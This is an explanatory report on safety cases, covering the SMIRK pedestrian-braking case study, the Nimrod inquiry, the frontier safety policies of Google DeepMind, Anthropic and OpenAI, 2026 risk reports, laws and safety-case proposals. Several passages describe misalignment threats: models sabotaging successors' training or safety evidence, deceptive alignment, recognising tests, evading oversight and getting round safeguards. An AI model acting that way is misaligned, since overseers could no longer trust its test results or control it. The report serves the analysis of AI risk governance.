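In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not written it. SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car is on course to hit one within four seconds, a neural network uses a camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it is.

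At a workshop, the researchers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The safety case covers only driving on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

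The researchers generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures, and another 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Their data requirements specified pedestrians between 10 and 100 metres away, seen from all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. They put different figures in each of the three datasets. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led its verification.

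To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK has a safeguard against out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The safeguard is a second network that compresses each image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK then ignores. The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
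|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, and they apply a limit of 3% when reporting their results. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, so it meets only the looser limit. The 93% target also has a weak basis, because they took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in their own tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

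The safeguard also created a problem that the averages don't show. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved the same figure, a male construction worker. None of the figures in the verification data had appeared in training, but his work clothes probably differed most from what the training data contained. This could be a serious weakness on real roads, where construction workers often have to stand in the carriageway. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so a single error can prevent it from braking at all.

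In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker. It never braked for the simple shapes. The researchers had chosen the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, it slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hardly slowed at all. This is puzzling, since even one second of hard braking should have slowed it considerably. Neither collision broke the main safety requirement, which was only that the car start braking when a collision was imminent, not that it avoid the collision.

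Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated roads contained hardly anything that the network could mistake for a person, and all the simple shapes had the same crude radar signal. The safeguard was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also left out deliberate attacks, because the automotive standard they followed excludes them. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the safety case required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

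### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of a government inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

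Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. None of the staff at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the case, and few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety", in which documents replace real precautions. He also warns that a GSN diagram can become self-fulfilling, because its top goal already states that the system is safe. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints about outsourced safety cases and audits that only followed the paperwork.

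Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing conclusion. A team that has to argue that its model is safe will naturally collect successful tests. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, suggests that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Regulators who read the company's argument may also start to think like the company.

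Defenders of safety cases reply that other methods are also prone to confirmation bias. In an exchange on a safety engineering mailing list, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft aren't badly affected by confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no systematic difference in how assessors treat them. These observations come from professional experience rather than a controlled comparison. They suggest that safety cases are no worse than the alternative, but the bias still needs to be addressed.

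Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that teams write them only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. This concession carries some weight because Habli and Hawkins helped to write AMLAS.

The Nimrod accident is stronger evidence against bad safety cases than against the method. The aircraft's design flaws went back to the 1960s, so the safety case did not create the danger, but it wasted the best opportunity to find it and reassured people who should have been worried. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, write them in-house and involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment. According to his later speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins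 and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases.

A new name alone would probably have changed little. A more direct remedy is to assign somebody outside the team to argue that the system is unsafe, with access to all the results and enough time to study them. For SMIRK, that person could have used the published tables to compare the written limits with the tested ones and to find out which pedestrians the safeguard was ignoring.

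## At which points do AI laboratories make safety decisions?

AI laboratories make safety decisions while training a model, around the time their own staff start using it, before releasing it, and when updating it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy for these decisions. All three policies are strictest about release, although by then a model may already be writing much of the laboratory's code. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have added deadlines for publishing or reporting risk assessments, but mostly leave the safety decisions to the companies.

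### From pre-training to updates

A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually goes through five stages:

- **Pre-training.** The laboratory trains a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents.
- **Post-training.** It trains the network further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks that a program can mark, so that the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.
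- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data.
- **External release.** Customers gain access, sometimes after a small group of testers.
- **Later updates.** The laboratory retrains the model, gives it new tools or changes its safeguards.

The stages overlap, and a laboratory may have many models at different stages. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic says it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

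CRISP-DM fits this process poorly because it begins with a business objective. The bank knew what its fraud model was for, so it could define success before collecting any data. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the uses customers will find, and a model could meet every commercial target and still help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Laboratories therefore begin their safety work with threat models and test for the abilities each threat depends on. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers further safeguards or review.

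CRISP-DM's order of phases also suits frontier models poorly, because they can cause harm well before deployment. Deciding about safety just before deployment makes sense for a fraud model, which cannot block anyone's card while it is in development. But in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, some models attacked real companies during evaluation. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also use internal deployment to sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

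### Google DeepMind

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and development (R&D). This version also adds lower "tracked" levels in two areas. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control.

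Assessment proceeds in four steps:

1. After a round of post-training, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. They look at its size, its scores on general tests and similar evidence.
2. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, they carry out a full assessment. A later version needs another one if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks.
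3. If the model crosses an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response. The gap allows for progress before the next assessment.
4. If the model has reached a critical level, staff write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before release.

The tests in the full assessment come from Google's threat models. Testers try to give the model the software tools and computing power that users might add later, since a model tested without them could seem less dangerous than the products built on it.

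What a threshold blocks depends on the type of risk:

| Critical level reached | Further development | Internal deployment | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with weapons | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security, and safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Machine learning R&D | Adequate security for the weights | The same, plus safeguards and a review if the use is high-risk | Adequate security, safeguards and a review |

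High-risk internal use means work that could enable a severe threat, such as automating machine learning research or building the company's security systems. Google treats misuse differently because it believes background checks and limits on access already deal with the danger from its own employees.

The rule for high-risk internal use requires a review if the model has reached one of the relevant levels, but the full assessment that would establish this is due only before external release. Google says it assesses models throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well check earlier, but the framework sets no deadline tied to internal use. A model reaches the lower of the two R&D levels when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster. Nobody can confirm this until it has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert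 threshold.

Google also gives itself wide discretion to decide what risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. One more source adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but if every laboratory reasons this way, the least careful release sets the standard for all of them. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the person or committee that makes the final decision.

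### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in September 2023, originally relied on AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Until early 2026, the company was committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. A complete rewrite in February 2026 replaced the fixed levels for future models with recurring Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

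Two reasons for the change were that lists of controls had proved too rigid and that the thresholds were getting harder to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The third reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. That may be true, but it justifies promising less and does not improve how risk is assessed. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not.

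Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model (one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research) and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Outside these situations, a worrying Risk Report does not automatically stop development or deployment, though the company says it would strongly consider a pause.

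The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every publicly deployed model, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, those doing large-scale research without human direction. The report sets out the threat models, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It also reviews decisions made since the last report to deploy models internally.

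The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. Google allows a similar argument in its framework but does not say that it needs higher-level approval.

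New models often appear between reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of concluding that the risks are significantly greater, regardless of when employees started using the model. If employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after they started.

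Anthropic made one such analysis between its February and August Risk Reports, for Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model's overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

The policy requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can also request a review at other times. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so its own judgement determines whether a review is required.

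### When has progress doubled?

That judgement is difficult because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

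"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, their effective computing power grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. Meeting the threshold would then require 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

In July, Anthropic clarified that automation does not count towards this threshold if the overall pace stays the same. Suppose other sources of progress are diminishing, so that effective computing power would now grow only threefold a year without AI tools, but AI keeps the growth at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the laboratory has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without speeding up. The objection is that the laboratory would already depend on AI for half its progress, so a misaligned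 model would have plenty of opportunities for sabotage. The policy covers that danger under a separate threshold for misalignment.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has since studied the question with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range would put Anthropic far short of the threshold, and the high end would put it well past. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot easily check.

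### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must add safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. This requirement makes the framework the most explicit of the three about harm before release.

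The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists three main categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating in either of the first two triggers stronger security and, for external release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, though the commentary offers this reading tentatively. According to the commentary, OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

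According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the leaders decide.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. Over a few days, tests of an unreleased model, Astra, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical level of ability. The company had reached that conclusion the night before.

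On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step.

The threshold seems to have affected work before release. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. Members of Congress wrote in a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. But these steps also followed the breach at Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed. OpenAI might have stopped for a few weeks after such an incident even without a written threshold.

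In mid-August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. The company thus had to decide important parts of its response after the model had come close to the threshold. That is a poor time to decide them, because the model already exists and a delay is expensive.

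There was also a dispute about who does the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's precautions by stage. Researchers keep models in isolated environments during development. During internal deployment, the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse on a large scale, and a separate process covers incidents and their disclosure.

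### How the policies compare

| Stage | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Compare new versions after post-training, and secure the weights of models that reach a critical level | Explain in Risk Reports why the benefits justify the risks | Add safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical |
| Internal deployment | Review the risk before high-risk use if the model has reached an R&D or misalignment level | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks | Probably add safeguards before large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity |
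| External release | Complete a full assessment and withhold the model until the remaining risk is acceptable | Publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Withhold a model rated High until safeguards are sufficient |
| Later updates | Reassess after a material increase in ability | Cover the model in the next Risk Report | Publish findings with each frontier release |
| Final decision | An unnamed governance body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |

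All three companies meet at least two of the four tests of a checkpoint, since they name the activity and require a record. Google and OpenAI also have rules that block release after a bad result, although terms such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently" let the companies decide how bad it must be. Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules about records and approval but the fewest automatic consequences. None of the three requires a separate safety approval before an ordinary pre-training run.

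Other developers have similar documents. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve companies in December 2025, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment were common. Policies that use the same terms can still differ greatly. Google and Anthropic both use thresholds and written arguments, but only Google says it will not release a model above a threshold until the remaining risk is acceptable.

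### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. The 30-day gap was the maximum allowed under a policy rule that had taken effect a week before the coverage date. The commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as 186 pages long, with three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons.

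The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument with eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment should cause little harm, that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, and that the threat modelling is good enough. Much of the evidence on prevention concerns safeguards for internal use, such as monitoring employees' sessions with the models, isolating the models and reviewing code.

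One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Individually, two of these support only a conclusion of "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion only if they are fairly independent.

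Suppose the odds of such misalignment are 1 to 4 based on experience with earlier models, and each of the other three lines of evidence divides those odds by three. The odds fall to 1 to 108, a probability of just under 1%. If all three share a flaw, they may together count as only one line of evidence, which would leave the odds at 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

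The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Axios attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Most of these became public after the coverage date, but the policy allows a report to include later information.

Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of automated research than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. METR (2026) had the same problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores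 on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten working days of access for its own tests. Outside evaluators depend more on information from the company as tests reach their limits.

The report also revealed an unreleased model, called Model 2. Anthropic's employees were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company had no plans to release it, so a policy that applied only to releases would not have covered it. The report includes a section on how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, although the policy requires only that the company publish an analysis afterwards.

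Anthropic uses contractors to hold conversations with its models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, in many cases inadequately.

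Anthropic used another of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red teaming. This is reassuring if the model did not miss many high-risk conversations.

The gap shows the value of requiring a company to report where its practice departed from its plans, and a weakness in dividing safeguards by stage. The contractors were using models before or alongside public release, under settings meant for employees, but without the checks that employees undergo. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other episodes that the report covers, including one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

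Anthropic also commissioned outside reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October, 67 days after the Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed 16 days later. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, almost four months had passed since the coverage date, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

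### What the law requires, and when

The laboratories wrote these policies voluntarily, but governments have begun to set dates. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents.

| Rule | Before or at release | During internal use | After an incident |
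|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A full risk assessment, and a report to the EU's AI Office, with a short delay allowed in some cases | Lighter evaluations at trigger points the company has set | A report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | A summary of risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
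| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety protocols | No fixed interval for assessments | A report within 72 hours |
| US pre-release access framework | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | None | None |

Companies can sign the voluntary European code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories choose their own trigger points for the lighter evaluations, such as an amount of computing power or a stage of development. Some assessment therefore happens during training, unlike in CRISP-DM.

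California's law is the clearest about internal deployment because it requires quarterly summaries even if a company releases nothing. Companies send these summaries to the state's emergency services office, not to the public. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it probably also encourages companies to promise less or to put their more ambitious goals in a different document.

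The US federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the government has gone further in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The government can therefore stop a release, but it has not published criteria for when it will do so.

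### A wait before the next model

Most of these rules are tied to release, but a laboratory may benefit most from a model, and take the most risk, when it uses the model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

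Such a wait would reverse the order in Anthropic's policy, under which an analysis of an internal model can appear weeks after employees start using it. It would also delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a team that spends 75 days with the old model does work that would have taken 60 days with the new one, so it loses 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the team loses about 37 days. The loss therefore grows as models become more useful for research, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine them.

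David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Large laboratories can hire compliance staff and withstand delays more easily than small ones. But a waiting period limited to much stronger models would mostly affect the leading laboratories, so the criticism applies better to the compulsory assessments and testing than to the wait.

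Foreign competition is a harder problem, because an American laboratory that waits may lose part of its lead to a Chinese one that does not. Anthropic made the same argument when it weakened its own commitments. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". A laboratory could release many improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait, and the tests that might measure the difference no longer register gains. Enforcement would require evaluators who can see which models a company's researchers are using, because outsiders cannot tell when a model is helping to build its successor.

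A wait of 60 to 90 days seems about right for an outside review, with little to spare. The two reviews of the August Risk Report appeared 67 and 83 days after its publication, and the company had spent up to a month after the report's coverage date writing it. If the wait began when the model was ready for internal use, reviewers would have to start before the company had finished its own assessment.

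## Do laboratory safety cases cover the whole lifecycle?

Laboratory safety cases cover only part of the lifecycle. Researchers who propose safety cases for frontier models mostly focus on showing that a finished model is safe to use or release, and pay little attention to how the developer designed and trained it. A safety engineer would start with the design and training decisions. Laboratories already do more safety work during training and after release than these researchers emphasise, but their policies rarely require them to build a model differently because of a hazard.

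### Two proposals from 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give developers six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its safeguards and the people who run it, and the decision at stake.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service.
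4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The finished case covers a fixed period of use, called the "deployment window", and the developer needs a new assessment to extend the window. Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during this period as an example of an acceptable risk.

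*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components instead. The scope sets out the system and the conditions under which the case holds, the objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments connect the fourth component, evidence, to the objectives. In the paper's example, a model is too risky if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million a year or more. The other paper's limit of 0.1% would be 10,000 times looser if the deployment window lasted a year. Both numbers are only illustrations, and the two papers define the harm differently, but there is clearly no agreed standard yet.

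A developer could not show by observation alone that a model meets the stricter limit. They would need about 30 million disaster-free years of use to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in ten million a year. They therefore have to argue indirectly, usually from what the model cannot do.

A laboratory's policy covers all of its models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that the safety case also has to justify the policy. A developer that shows its model is below a capability threshold must still explain why models below that threshold are safe.

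### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories, which Buhl and colleagues also use.

| Argument | Claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | The tests missed an ability |
| Control | The model might be able to, but the safeguards prevent it | Somebody finds a way round the safeguards |
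| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves differently outside the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser is wrong or dishonest |

For an inability argument, a red team first lists the ways a person or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for dangerous ones. If the model fails them, the developer trains it further on human demonstrations, in case the ability was present but hidden. The developer must also argue that the ability will not appear during the deployment window and that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers.

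Clymer and colleagues rate these tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to stop working for very capable models, which will have some of the dangerous abilities. This has already happened in cybersecurity. After OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical threshold in September 2026, it could no longer claim that the model was unable to carry out serious attacks, and had to rely on safeguards. Safeguards can fail at any time after release, so control arguments need evidence from the whole period of use. None of the sixteen example arguments that Clymer and colleagues assessed got top marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models.

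### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think these proposals adopt the name "safety case" but too little of the method. They first address the reason both 2024 papers give for using safety cases, which is that several safety-critical industries already do. That is a good reason only if AI developers adopt the techniques as well as the name.

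Feakins and colleagues find that the main technique missing from the frontier proposals is a through-life argument. Aircraft engineers test what happens when birds hit an engine, but the case for the engine's safety also rests on careful decisions throughout its design. The frontier proposals rely mainly on searching the finished model for dangerous behaviour. If the developer finds none, it argues that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues say that this would not be enough in any other safety-critical industry.

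Feakins and colleagues also find the definitions of harm inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether accidentally training a model towards slightly the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A narrow definition can leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a sycophantic model.

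Safety engineers then try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. The team tracks the hazards in a hazard log, often linked to a list of the actions needed to deal with them.

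Feakins and colleagues apply this order to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pre-training data contain relevant science, and the developer cannot remove all of it, so it uses people's ratings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on people's ratings makes the model more sycophantic. The example shows the order of work well, but it gives no estimate of the risk at any step, so the owner would have little to base the decision on.

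The critique applies most strongly to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions and only mention that developers could adapt their framework to training. Even they want auditors to keep checking a case after release and to revoke approval if it no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues go further by advising developers to sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and keep records for the final case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief, so their complaint is partly about emphasis.

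Two of their smaller objections are less convincing. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for wanting to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to be flexible. But a regulator can use a safety argument to explain why a rule exists and still accept other arguments where no rule fits. They also object to "risk cases", in which outsiders argue that a system is dangerous, because Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want reviewers to read both.

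A harder problem is that AI developers understand their designs less well than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade will change the chance of failure, but nobody can yet predict with similar precision how a change in the training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive. Developers should still record such decisions and the reasons for them, but their safety cases will have to rely more on testing than those in aviation do.

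### An argument for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues outline an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide it into two hazardous events, weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests while pursuing other aims. For each event, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Filled in with measures like those in the research they cite, the outline might look like this:

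| Stage | Deceptive alignment | Weapons-related capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model with deliberative alignment and test whether it acts covertly | Filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data |
| Deployment | Monitor the model for signs of deception | Block dangerous requests and answers with separate classifiers |
| After deployment | Investigate suspicious behaviour and repeat the tests | Check the classifiers against new ways of evading them |

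This structure makes gaps easy to see. A developer with excellent classifiers but no policy on training data would have an empty cell in the right-hand column. The structure also makes the argument less dependent on one kind of test, which matters because a model that recognises tests might pass all of them.

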